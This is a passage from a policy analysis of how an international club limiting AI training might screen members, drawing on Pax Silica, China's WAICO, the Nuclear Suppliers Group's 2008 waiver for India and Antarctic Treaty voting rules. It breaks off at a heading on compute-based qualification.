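When founders are judging a single state, a little evidence about that state can outweigh the average for its political system. Suppose the autocracy opens a sensitive data centre to inspectors, and states that would keep the limit are three times as likely to do this as states that would violate it. The probability that the autocracy would keep the limit rises from 40% to 67%. If the democracy does something that violators are three times as likely to do, its probability falls from 70% to 44%. The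 autocracy is now more likely to keep the limit, even though the democracy started 30 percentage points ahead.

A state's political system helps founders judge how likely a violation is to leak, who could punish a leader for it, and whether a promise would survive a change of government. It reveals much less about whether the current government wants security or dominance. Founders could therefore use it to decide what to check after a state joins, for example by relying more on inspectors where journalists can't report freely. A limit covering both the United States and China would probably need equally strict inspections in each, since neither government would accept a rule that relied on the other's honesty.

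## Screening by security alignment: Pax Silica and China's rival organization

Christina Davis studied more than 200 multilateral economic organizations and found that a state was significantly more likely to belong to one if it was geopolitically aligned with the other members. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025) describes two measures of alignment: formal alliances and how similarly states vote at the United Nations. Trade ties also raised the chance of membership, but alignment predicted it better than the quality of a state's economic policies or government did. Allies also entered faster and on easier terms. Japan and South Korea joined the postwar trade regime with help as Cold War allies, while the Soviet Union and China stayed outside for decades, even though the regime was in principle open to any government that controlled its own trade policy.

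Davis writes that leaders have treated alignment as the best way to choose whom to trust. If so, it serves the same purpose as the entry price in M2, because members who can't see an applicant's intentions judge it by its allies instead. But members might admit the same states if they only wanted to reward their allies. Membership also depends on which states want to join.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

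In December 2025 the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The group wants to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories call for reducing "excessive dependencies" and cooperating to protect sensitive technology. They also say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration is not binding and doesn't forbid signatories from joining other groups. The signatories call trustworthy AI systems essential but don't limit how powerful those systems may become.

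Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined Pax Silica in January 2026 (Jewish Insider, 2026, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*). India, which was once outside most nuclear trade, followed in February as its tensions with Washington over tariffs and energy eased (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). In June, the European Commission announced that it had signed for the European Union (European Commission, 2026, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*). By August there were 25 signatories. Taiwan, which dominates advanced chipmaking, took part in key sessions without formally signing, according to Decode39.

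The group offers some club goods. Members can take part in shared AI investments, and the State Department has announced plans for a $250 million fund. It has also proposed spending up to $50 million on a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would speed up approved shipments. Public records don't show how much of the $250 million the government has committed or spent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

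In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Some were outside Pax Silica, including Bahrain, which the group had not formally admitted, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories favour a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and plan to explore exporting AI technology together. They describe their shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law", whereas GPAI's founders had named human rights and democratic values.

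Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who convenes the group's meetings, said more bluntly that people should appreciate "there's no ceiling to technology" (IANS, 2026, *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*).

### A Chinese-led group with an open door

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 members, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

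WAICO could grow quickly because it set few conditions for membership. As Guey and colleagues describe the proposal, any sovereign state could join, whatever its values or political system. They call WAICO a case of "competitive regime creation", in which states dissatisfied with existing bodies build a new one to contest the rules. They also scored each organization in their study out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one a month before its founding, though the signed agreement may have added some of the missing features.

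Joining WAICO therefore reveals almost nothing about a state's intentions. WAICO's founding ideas could also make it awkward to limit AI. China said in a paper it took to a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that all countries have the right to choose their own path of technological development. A cap on training would restrict that choice. But states can agree to restrict themselves, and the Chinese action plan announced alongside the WAICO proposal lists safety and controllability among its principles.

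### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined both groups. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter that would make such states choose (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The department addressed the draft to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Its officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", though the draft did not name China.

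The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send it or whether it would change the text first. A week later the department had not publicly adopted the position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). On 13 September Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups, and Washington was signalling that it might not be able to stay in both for long, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. There seems to be no public report that the department has sent the letter. Exclusivity therefore remains a proposal, and Kazakhstan has not broken any condition it accepted when it signed.

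Kazakhstan has long sought practical relations with competing powers instead of aligning with one bloc, and its mineral resources give it bargaining power. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. A company there also plans to produce gallium, a metal used in some chips. Institutions rarely expel members, and expelling Kazakhstan would weaken the supply chains that Pax Silica exists to protect.

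### The San Francisco Declaration and Beijing's response

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members (the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India) signed a further declaration in San Francisco, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They agreed to protect technologies that could give hostile states a military or intelligence advantage, along with infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups and described themselves as "aligned partners". Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign within days, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026).

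The inner group includes Qatar and the UAE, monarchies whose rulers do not face elections, so it does not require members to be democracies. The reported terms also do not forbid members to join WAICO, but none of the ten is known to belong to it, so such a ban would have required no change from them.

China's Foreign Ministry objected, repeating that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that cutting China out would raise costs and deprive foreign companies of a large market. It also cited a news report that American export controls had accelerated the growth of China's chipmakers. If so, exclusion reduces the value of the reward that could later bring China into an agreement.

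By Kydd's reasoning, Beijing has some grounds for suspicion, because founders who wished it harm could have chosen the same members. But China objects to most American-led technology groups, so its complaint is weak evidence of how threatened it feels. The two presidents still reached their agreement on military AI in Shenzhen four days after the declaration.

### What giving up a rival group would reveal

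If the United States adopted the rule in the draft letter, a state would have to forgo WAICO membership to belong to Pax Silica. Britain and Japan would give up almost nothing, since neither was likely to join WAICO anyway, and the other members would learn nothing new about them. Kazakhstan would make a real sacrifice. The sacrifice would grow if WAICO acquired a budget and began to offer its members computing power or training.

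A state that made the sacrifice would show that it valued the American-led group more than the Chinese-led one. It might do so because it shared Washington's aims or because it couldn't do without American chips. The choice would look the same in both cases, but a state that joined out of dependence could leave when Chinese chips became good enough.

A state's loyalty or dependence doesn't show whether it would keep a limit on AI. A cooperator loses about as much as an exploiter by giving up WAICO, so requiring this doesn't distinguish between them. If membership is worth 10 to a cooperator and 14 to an exploiter, as in the earlier example, both would join at a loss of 8, but only the exploiter would join at a loss of 12.

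The AI Opportunity Statement could bias the selection further. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, which a government that wanted strict limits might be reluctant to sign. A signature on either Pax Silica declaration, however, is poor evidence for or against a wish to limit AI. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that, three months after signing the Pax Silica Declaration, the European Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Dutch government, which published that call, was due to sign the San Francisco Declaration two months later. Governments evidently see no contradiction between securing their chip supply and restraining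 what developers do with the chips.

A government can make large sacrifices for a security partnership without revealing its intentions about AI. The Philippine government has agreed to develop an industrial hub for Pax Silica about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people have protested against it, and that activists fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Going ahead despite this opposition shows how much the government wants the investment or the American connection, but not whether it would tolerate a secret training run.

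In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 proposed a system that comes closer to the kind of condition M2 needs. It would continuously verify where the company's American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. A state that accepted such tracking would find it harder to train a forbidden model in secret, so accepting it would be some evidence of the state's AI intentions. But G42 designed the system to meet Pax Silica's compliance requirements, and a limit on training would need similar tracking in the United States, where most of the chips are.

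### The case for demanding loyalty

Supporters of the exclusivity rule can fairly reply that Pax Silica exists to stop hostile states from cutting off supplies or obtaining sensitive technology, not to limit AI. Loyalty matters a great deal for that purpose. China has already used its near-monopoly over some critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. Helberg presented AI supply chains to American lawmakers as a question of survival, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. The official who spoke to Reuters doubted that a state could be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative China designed to advance a competing one.

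The members don't know which side a partner would prefer in a crisis, and its security alignment is direct evidence of that preference. One unreliable member can also do a lot of damage. If each of 25 members independently has a 1% chance of leaking protected technology in a given year, the chance of a year without a leak is 0.99 to the power 25, or about 78%. If one of those members has a 20% chance instead, the chance of a year without a leak falls to about 63%.

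A loyalty test could not rule out leaks. Without the unreliable member, the other 24 would still have about a 21% chance of at least one leak, by the same arithmetic. Companies and smugglers can divert chips even from a country whose government is loyal. The Super Micro indictment, for example, concerned men linked to an American company. The members would need chip records and inspections even if they could exclude every state of doubtful loyalty.

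WAICO membership is also a crude measure of the risk. The Times of Central Asia calls Washington's concern understandable but argues that the important questions are what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether this affects particular Pax Silica projects. A rule against passing on controlled chips, or against Chinese control of protected facilities, would address the danger more directly, and Kazakhstan could accept it while staying in both groups.

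However, that would not satisfy those who want to weaken China. According to Reuters, the United States hopes that making countries choose will deprive China of resources in the AI race. M2 does not cover this motive.

A more ambitious defence of Pax Silica is that loyal suppliers could one day help enforce a limit on AI by withholding chips from a state that broke it. The group may well acquire that power, but its use for this purpose would depend on the United States, the group's leading member. Neither Helberg's remark about ceilings nor Trump's position on regulation suggests that this would happen soon.

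### How the two groups bid for members

States that can choose between two groups can ask more of each, though the effect depends on whether they may belong to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership in the American-led group is worth 10 to a state, and membership in WAICO is worth 7 and requires nothing in return. The American-led group wants to inspect the state's data centres, which would reduce the value of its membership to the state by 5.

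| American-led group's conditions | State's gain if it accepts | State's gain from WAICO alone | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 7 | Joins both |
| Inspection | 12 | 7 | Joins both and admits inspectors |
| Leaving WAICO | 10 | 7 | Leaves WAICO |
| Inspection and leaving WAICO | 5 | 7 | Stays in WAICO alone |

The American-led group can get either inspection or exclusivity at the current value of membership, but not both. A state will give up only so much to join, so if the founders require exclusivity, they have less room for a condition that would reveal something about AI. To get both, they would have to make membership worth more than 12, or more than 14 if WAICO then raised its own value from 7 to 9.

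They could raise their offer mainly with chips, investment and access to models. An exploiter may want these even more than a cooperator does, so each round of bidding could make the group more attractive to the states it should worry about most. The alternative to raising the offer is to drop the inspectors.

Allowing dual membership does not always preserve the stricter condition. If both groups offered much the same thing, such as cheap computing power, the second membership would add little. If the two together were worth only 11 instead of 17, a state that admitted inspectors would gain 6, less than the 7 it could get from WAICO alone, so it would refuse them. Competition weakens conditions most when the rivals' benefits are close substitutes. They probably aren't now, since Chinese companies can't yet match the best American chips in quantity or quality. China's offer may also shrink.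 Xi has promoted Chinese models that anyone can download, but Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of the leading ones.

There are a few early signs of bidding. Asia Society suggests that Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica could negotiate together for factories that process their minerals, transfers of technology, or advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. Advance notice would weaken a tool that the United States might need to punish a violation. The terms of entry may have softened too. The Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025 included a sentence about President Trump's wish for American leadership in economic diplomacy, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. A copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that sentence, an omission that would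 make the text easier for other governments to sign.

Many middle powers are "joining everything", according to a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Science and Technology Daily cites with approval. If that continues, an exclusivity rule would force the United States to turn away useful partners or make exceptions, and each exception would weaken the rule for everyone else.

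Competition between groups can also have benefits. Earlier research that Guey and colleagues cite found that rival forums can experiment and adapt in ways that a single body might not. The bidding could even make conditions stricter if the states that both sides want asked for restraint instead of chips. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and its government has already called for mandatory testing. It could make its supply-chain cooperation depend on other members accepting the tests.

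## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 2008 waiver for India

Governments that export nuclear technology have tied their sales to inspections for decades. They coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 2008 made an exception for India, a nuclear-armed state that has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India later applied to join the group but is still not a member. The group is probably the closest precedent for an AI club based on control of chips, and India's case shows what can happen when an important outsider can't meet a club's main criterion.

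### A club of exporters

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. The test broke its promises to Canada and the United States to use their technology only for peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. The main exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group a year later. The group has no treaty of its own. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government carries them out through its own laws and export licences, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026). They cover reactors, fuel and other nuclear goods, as well as ordinary industrial equipment that could help make a bomb.

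From 1992 the members required most buyers to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear facilities. The rule exempted the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a device before 1967. India tested too late to qualify. To buy reactors or fuel, it would have had to open its weapons programme to inspectors and, in effect, give up its weapons.

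According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the group admits new members by consensus, under a procedure it adopted in 1993. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* lists five factors that members consider. An applicant should be able to supply controlled goods, follow the guidelines, and have export laws that enforce them. It should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent, such as a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons, and comply with it fully. It should also support wider efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

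*Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (Hibbs 2016) points out that the group has never made any of these factors strictly compulsory. France was a founding member but did not join the treaty until 1992. Other suppliers wanted France in the group partly to encourage it to follow the treaty's ban on helping other states get nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was also a founder, although it was an adversary of all the others. When China joined in 2004, members had doubts about its export controls because Chinese organisations had sold sensitive technology to worrying destinations. In each case the members preferred to have a doubtful supplier inside the group, which is the opposite of what we would expect from M2.

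### How India obtained the waiver

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy. They then needed the IAEA's board to approve new inspections, the suppliers to waive the 1992 rule, and the US Congress to approve the deal.

India first divided its nuclear facilities into civilian and military ones. It offered to place eight more power reactors under inspection by 2014, which would bring the total to 14 of its 22 and leave the other eight closed to inspectors. The IAEA's board approved the arrangement on 1 August 2008. The waiver, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists this plan among India's commitments, most of which required little change.

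| What India pledged | How much it had to change |
|---|---|
| To separate its civilian facilities and open them to inspectors | A good deal, since eight more reactors came under inspection |
| To give the IAEA wider powers at civilian sites | Little, because military sites stayed closed |
| To keep enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, from states without it | Little, since this was already its policy |
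| To follow the group's export guidelines and control lists | Some, including a new export law in 2005 |
| To continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and support a treaty to end production of bomb material | Little, because the moratorium dated from 1998 and production could continue until states agreed on a treaty |

At a first meeting in August 2008, members proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted to stop nuclear trade automatically if India tested another nuclear device and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption without such terms.

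The group met again in Vienna on 4 September. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava 2008) reports that seven states were still holding out at the end of the first day. The next day, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated India's pledges. According to VOA, the Austrian government said it accepted the waiver after India promised not to start a new arms race or share nuclear technology. The dispute over enrichment became easier to settle because members expected to adopt a general rule that would exclude India anyway, and none said it planned to sell India enrichment technology.

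American pressure also mattered. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice telephoned foreign officials throughout the talks. When China called for another round of meetings, Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation did not attend the last day. One diplomat told Reuters afterwards that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent". The members adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September, with only about a dozen changes, which the Carnegie Endowment called superficial.

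The waiver allows members to sell nuclear goods to India for civilian facilities under inspection. It cites India's pledges as its basis, but a new nuclear test would not end trade automatically. Any member could call a meeting, but a joint cut-off would require consensus, so a single state could block it. Individual suppliers can still stop their own sales. New Zealand said it would treat the exemption as void if India tested, and Japan called an end to trade "the logical consequence" of a test. American law also requires a cut-off after a test unless the president intervenes.

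India gained most of the commercial benefits of good standing without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, but India has no vote on them. This resembles the associate membership that Adan and colleagues proposed for AI institutes, except that India also got the main reward, which was trade.

Trade grew slowly. India signed agreements with several suppliers, including France, Russia and Canada, but its liability law was one of the barriers to foreign investment until Parliament repealed it in December 2025 (India Gazette, *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*). Australia agreed to sell India uranium only in July 2026, after twelve years (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). A month later, the Indian government proposed rules to open its market to proven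 foreign reactors (Business Standard, 2026, *India opens nuclear power sector to proven foreign reactor technology*).

### India's application for a seat

India applied for full membership in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. Kimball (2016), in *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, describes a letter in which Secretary of State John Kerry called India "like-minded" and asked doubtful governments not to block a consensus. China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to the group's chair four days later. He objected to any formal discussion of particular applicants and called treaty membership a prerequisite.

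The members failed to agree at their meeting in Seoul that June. India blamed procedural hurdles raised by "one country", but other governments, including some that publicly backed India, also wanted to settle general criteria first. China's Foreign Ministry called membership of the treaty "a mandatory standard" and warned that the whole system would collapse if states kept making exceptions. That standard is stricter than the group's own list of factors and would have kept France out in 1975.

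China's motives are hard to establish. It may have been defending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or keeping a rival from gaining status and a vote. The treaty criterion also excludes Pakistan, China's close partner, which slightly favours the first explanation. But keeping both countries out protected Pakistan, because India could have vetoed Pakistan's application if India had joined alone.

China proposed a two-step process in which members would agree on a formula for every applicant outside the treaty before considering any one country. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, drafted such a formula in December 2016. It contained nine commitments, including keeping civilian facilities separate, accepting inspections, conducting no nuclear tests, and not blocking other applicants from outside the treaty.

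The Arms Control Association, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, criticised the draft membership formula in *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. India could claim that it had met the conditions in 2008. Pakistan would have had to meet them too, and would still have needed a separate waiver to buy reactors from most members. A formula with the same wording for every state can therefore still favour the one that helped to inspire it.

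Several governments wanted applicants to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016). Every existing member had signed it. Signing would have revealed more about India's intentions than repeating a voluntary pledge, because India wanted to keep the option of testing nuclear weapons if China or Pakistan did. By then, however, the group had little leverage, because members had given India access to their markets in 2008 and could now offer only a vote and some prestige.

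India has joined three similar groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. China belongs to none of them. These groups also decide by consensus, and Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the missile group in 2015 over a dispute about two Italian marines whom India accused of killing two fishermen. India joined the missile group a few weeks after the second marine returned home.

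In 2026 the suppliers' group still has 48 members, and India and Pakistan are not among them. The chair's statement to the treaty's review conference in May mentioned neither country's application. In June Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India has had such support for ten years, but the group has not reached a consensus on admitting it.

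### Two verdicts on the waiver

Srivastava judged the waiver favourably because India would not disarm and nobody could realistically expect it to sign the treaty. Without the waiver, most of its reactors would have stayed uninspected. He expected about 90% of Indian facilities to come under inspection eventually, and wrote that India's later conduct would be the best test of the deal.

India's conduct has been fairly good. It has not tested a weapon since 1998, and Hibbs noted in 2016 that concerns about its candidacy did not come from exports to states seeking weapons. But India had shown the same restraint for a decade before the waiver, so the waiver may explain little of its restraint since. The clearest gains from the waiver are the extra inspections and India's promise to follow export guidelines that it had long regarded as a form of neocolonialism.

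Kimball (2008) called the waiver a "disaster". India was still making material for bombs, and imported fuel for its civilian reactors would free its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Kimball predicted that Pakistan would increase its own production in turn. The Arms Control Association later reported that Pakistan had sped up production of bomb material and deployed short-range nuclear weapons in response. Pakistan also had other reasons to do this, such as India's larger army, so it is uncertain how much the waiver contributed. Hibbs points out that the agreement giving inspectors wider powers in India turned out to be extremely limited in scope.

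Critics also cite China's reactor sales to Pakistan. When China joined the group in 2004, it said that an earlier agreement committed it to finish a second reactor at Chashma. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reports that, according to people who were there, China also said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more reactors. By 2010 it was preparing to sell two more. Hibbs (2010) argues in *The Breach* that the Indian deal made the new sales possible, and points out that China pressed ahead only when foreign companies were ready to sell to India.

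The American government said that China's sale of reactors to Pakistan would need an exception like India's unless an earlier agreement covered it, according to The Washington Times (2010). China never asked for an exception, and the group's other members could not agree on a response. All six of Pakistan's working reactors are now Chinese, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*. A seventh is under construction at Chashma for about $4.8 billion, financed largely by Chinese credit (Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*).

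The timing supports the critics, but China might have made the sales without the waiver. It had supplied Pakistan for years and had its own strategic reasons to continue. The new reactor will also be open to inspectors under an arrangement the IAEA's board approved unanimously in March 2026, as Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan’s application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026) reports. The waiver more certainly made it harder for the United States, which had just led the effort to set aside the same rule, to object to the sales.

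Strategic weight clearly helped India. Officials from some member governments have said that they want India in the group for national and geostrategic reasons. Pakistan got no comparable exemption, but this is limited evidence that strategic weight mattered, because a black-market nuclear network had operated from Pakistan until 2003. India's export record made a waiver defensible, but its size and usefulness as a partner probably explain why the United States worked for three years to obtain one.

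### What an exception does to the rule

Giving up nuclear weapons is a large sacrifice, so other states can infer something about a state's intentions from its treaty membership. An exception can weaken that signal by rewarding states that refuse to give them up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear trade is worth 10 to a state and the option of building weapons is worth 7. Joining the treaty means gaining the first and giving up the second, which leaves the state 3 better off. An exemption would let it have both, so it does better to hold out if it thinks the chance of an immediate exemption is above 30%. But India waited 34 years after its first test. If the state values each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's, trade that starts in 34 years is worth only about 1.7 today. That is less than the 3 it gains by joining, so it would not hold out even if the exemption were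 certain. It would hold out for a certain exemption if the wait were 23 years or less. The damage from one exception therefore depends on whether other states expect the next one to come sooner.

Consensus creates a separate problem, because a single member can block an applicant. If each of 48 members had an independent 2% chance of objecting, the applicant would have only a 38% chance of getting in. Members can also demand something unrelated in return for their consent, as Italy seems to have done. Lewis (2008) wondered what the United States had traded for China's cooperation on the waiver. Hibbs wrote in early 2016 that no member had ever blocked an otherwise agreed candidate for national reasons. India's application later that year made this record much harder to sustain.

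Once it joins, the applicant gets the same power to block other applicants. Grossi's clause on blocking was meant to stop India from using that power against Pakistan, which was a reasonable concern. Shrivastav reports in *Pakistan’s BRICS Bid Stalls As India Opposes Entry Despite Russia, China Support* that India's opposition has since stalled Pakistan's bid to join BRICS, where admission also requires consensus.

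Majority voting would prevent a single member from blocking applicants, but an outvoted supplier could ignore the guidelines, which are voluntary. Another approach is to let countries follow the guidelines without joining, as Israel has formally told the group it does. According to a 2011 estimate, 110 countries could supply controlled dual-use goods and more than half of them were outside the group, so whether those outsiders restrict their exports may matter more than whether they join.

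### Chips and models as the supplied goods

An AI suppliers' club could copy the 2008 bargain with India. Its members could sell chips to an outsider for civilian data centres under inspection, leave the outsider's military data centres uninspected, and ask it to follow the club's export rules without giving it a vote in the club. This would be easier to negotiate than full membership, and it would give inspectors access to sites they could not otherwise see.

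Chip imports would raise the same problem as uranium imports. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for civilian work and 40,000 for military work. If it buys another 60,000 for inspected civilian centres, it can move all of its original chips to military use. Inspectors would find every imported chip doing permitted work, even though the state's military computing power had risen to two and a half times its previous level. A waiver for chips would therefore need a limit on the state's total computing power, or at least an estimate of how much computing power the imports would free for other uses.

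Suppliers of AI would also have less leverage after a sale than nuclear suppliers do. A reactor needs fuel for decades, so a supplier can punish a violation by withholding the next delivery. A chip keeps working without further deliveries, though it becomes outdated. Nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded. Access to a model or computing power over the internet is more like reactor fuel, because the supplier can end it at any time.

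China's position differs most from India's. India mainly wanted to buy, and the 1992 rule hurt it because most potential suppliers usually followed the rule. China makes its own AI chips and releases strong models, so a club that excluded it could slow its progress but couldn't set the terms on which other countries obtained AI. India, the largest country that the nuclear suppliers left outside, became a partner of the AI suppliers when it joined Pax Silica in February 2026.

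The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group brought in the Soviet Union because a rival exporter outside the rules could have undercut everyone else. The same reasoning favours including China in any AI group meant to control what spreads to other countries. The reasoning is weaker for a group meant to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, which is one purpose of current chip controls.

An AI group would also have no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the nuclear criterion its authority. Nearly every state had accepted that treaty, so China could argue in 2016 that it was defending a common rule rather than its own. China would regard an AI criterion written by its competitors as their preference. Founders should be especially careful with cut-off dates. If an agreement let states keep any system trained before a certain day but banned later ones, latecomers would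 be in India's position, able to join only by giving up what the first members had kept.

China's sales to Pakistan suggest that, if it joined an AI group, the terms covering existing contracts would need the most care. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it relied on an existing agreement whose scope the other members apparently understood differently, and six years later they had no settled way to resolve the disagreement. An AI group could require each applicant to publish its existing contracts for chips, data centres and model access, with quantities and end dates, before members vote on its admission.

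## Screening by capability: from Antarctic research stations to AI compute

The Nuclear Suppliers Group expects an applicant to be able to supply nuclear goods. This shows whether the applicant matters to the group, but not what the applicant wants. The Antarctic Treaty relies much more heavily on a test of capability. Any member of the United Nations can join the treaty, but a state that joins gets a say in decisions only if it does substantial research in Antarctica. An AI group could similarly give votes to states that host enough computing power. It would then include both the United States and China, which tests of values, political system or alliances tend to separate.

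### How states earn a vote in Antarctica

Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959): Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them had worked in the Antarctic during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme in 1957 and 1958. This is how both Cold War rivals became founders. Neither had to convince the other of its good intentions. They also gave up little, because the treaty banned military bases and nuclear explosions on a continent where they had no weapons.

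Under *The Antarctic Treaty*, the founders keep their votes even if they stop doing research. A state that joins later has a vote only "during such times as" it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial research activity there", such as setting up a scientific station or sending an expedition. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, explains that the state must also have accepted the treaty's environmental protocol, and that every existing voting member must agree to give it a vote. The voting members take all their decisions by consensus, so in practice any one of them can veto a decision.

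A station is expensive for a science budget but not for a government. Britain's Halley VI, which opened in 2013, cost about £26 million, and Brazil spent about $100 million replacing a station that burned down in 2012. Ships and supply flights add yearly costs. Working at another country's station is much cheaper. The Netherlands gained its vote in 1990 without a station of its own, and Dutch scientists now have laboratories at a British one.

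In 1977 Poland became the first later entrant to gain a vote, and by 1990 thirteen more of today's voting members had followed, including China, India, Brazil and West Germany. The members spent much of the 1980s negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica, so a vote might have been worth a lot of money. At least six of the new entrants built stations on King George Island, which is relatively easy to reach. Since the members agreed to ban mining in 1991, only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic have gained votes. The timing suggests that some governments were paying for influence as much as for science, though by 1990 most countries with a serious polar programme already had a vote.

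The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty now counts 29 members with a vote and 29 without. In theory a later entrant that stopped its research would lose its vote, but none ever has.

### Why research has not settled the latest applications

Belarus applied for voting rights in 2019 and Canada in 2021. When the members met in Hiroshima in May 2026, they did not reach consensus on either request or on a third from Türkiye. Procedural problems delayed a fourth request, from Colombia.

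Ukraine has openly blocked Belarus for supporting Russia's invasion. The director of Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center also pointed out in 2024 that Belarus had only a seasonal station. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research. In Hiroshima, Russia objected that Canada had no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure and no fully developed national programme. The treaty's wording can support this objection, but the members had accepted the Netherlands even though it had no station.

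The official record mixes political and scientific reasons. According to Shibata (2024), the members' report that year cited politics and the quality of the science in Belarus's case, and the lack of national activities reported in the treaty's information system in Canada's case. Ferrada argues that the applications became linked, so opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. India went further in 2026, arguing that the members should admit all the applicants or none, as Odessa Journal reported. Japan, the host, had asked the members to consider each application on its merits. Türkiye seemed to come close to admission in private talks, according to the Lowy Institute.

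The Antarctic requirement of "substantial" research is vague enough that members can judge an applicant's research insufficient when they dislike its foreign policy. Compute is easier to measure, so an AI group could set a compute threshold and admit any state that reached it. But members would then be unable to refuse a state they had good reason to fear.

The Antarctic members deal with distrust through inspections. Any state with a vote may send observers to inspect any other state's station. In January 2026, the United States inspected sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The research test determines which states take part in decisions, and the inspections check whether they keep to the treaty.

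### Who would qualify on compute

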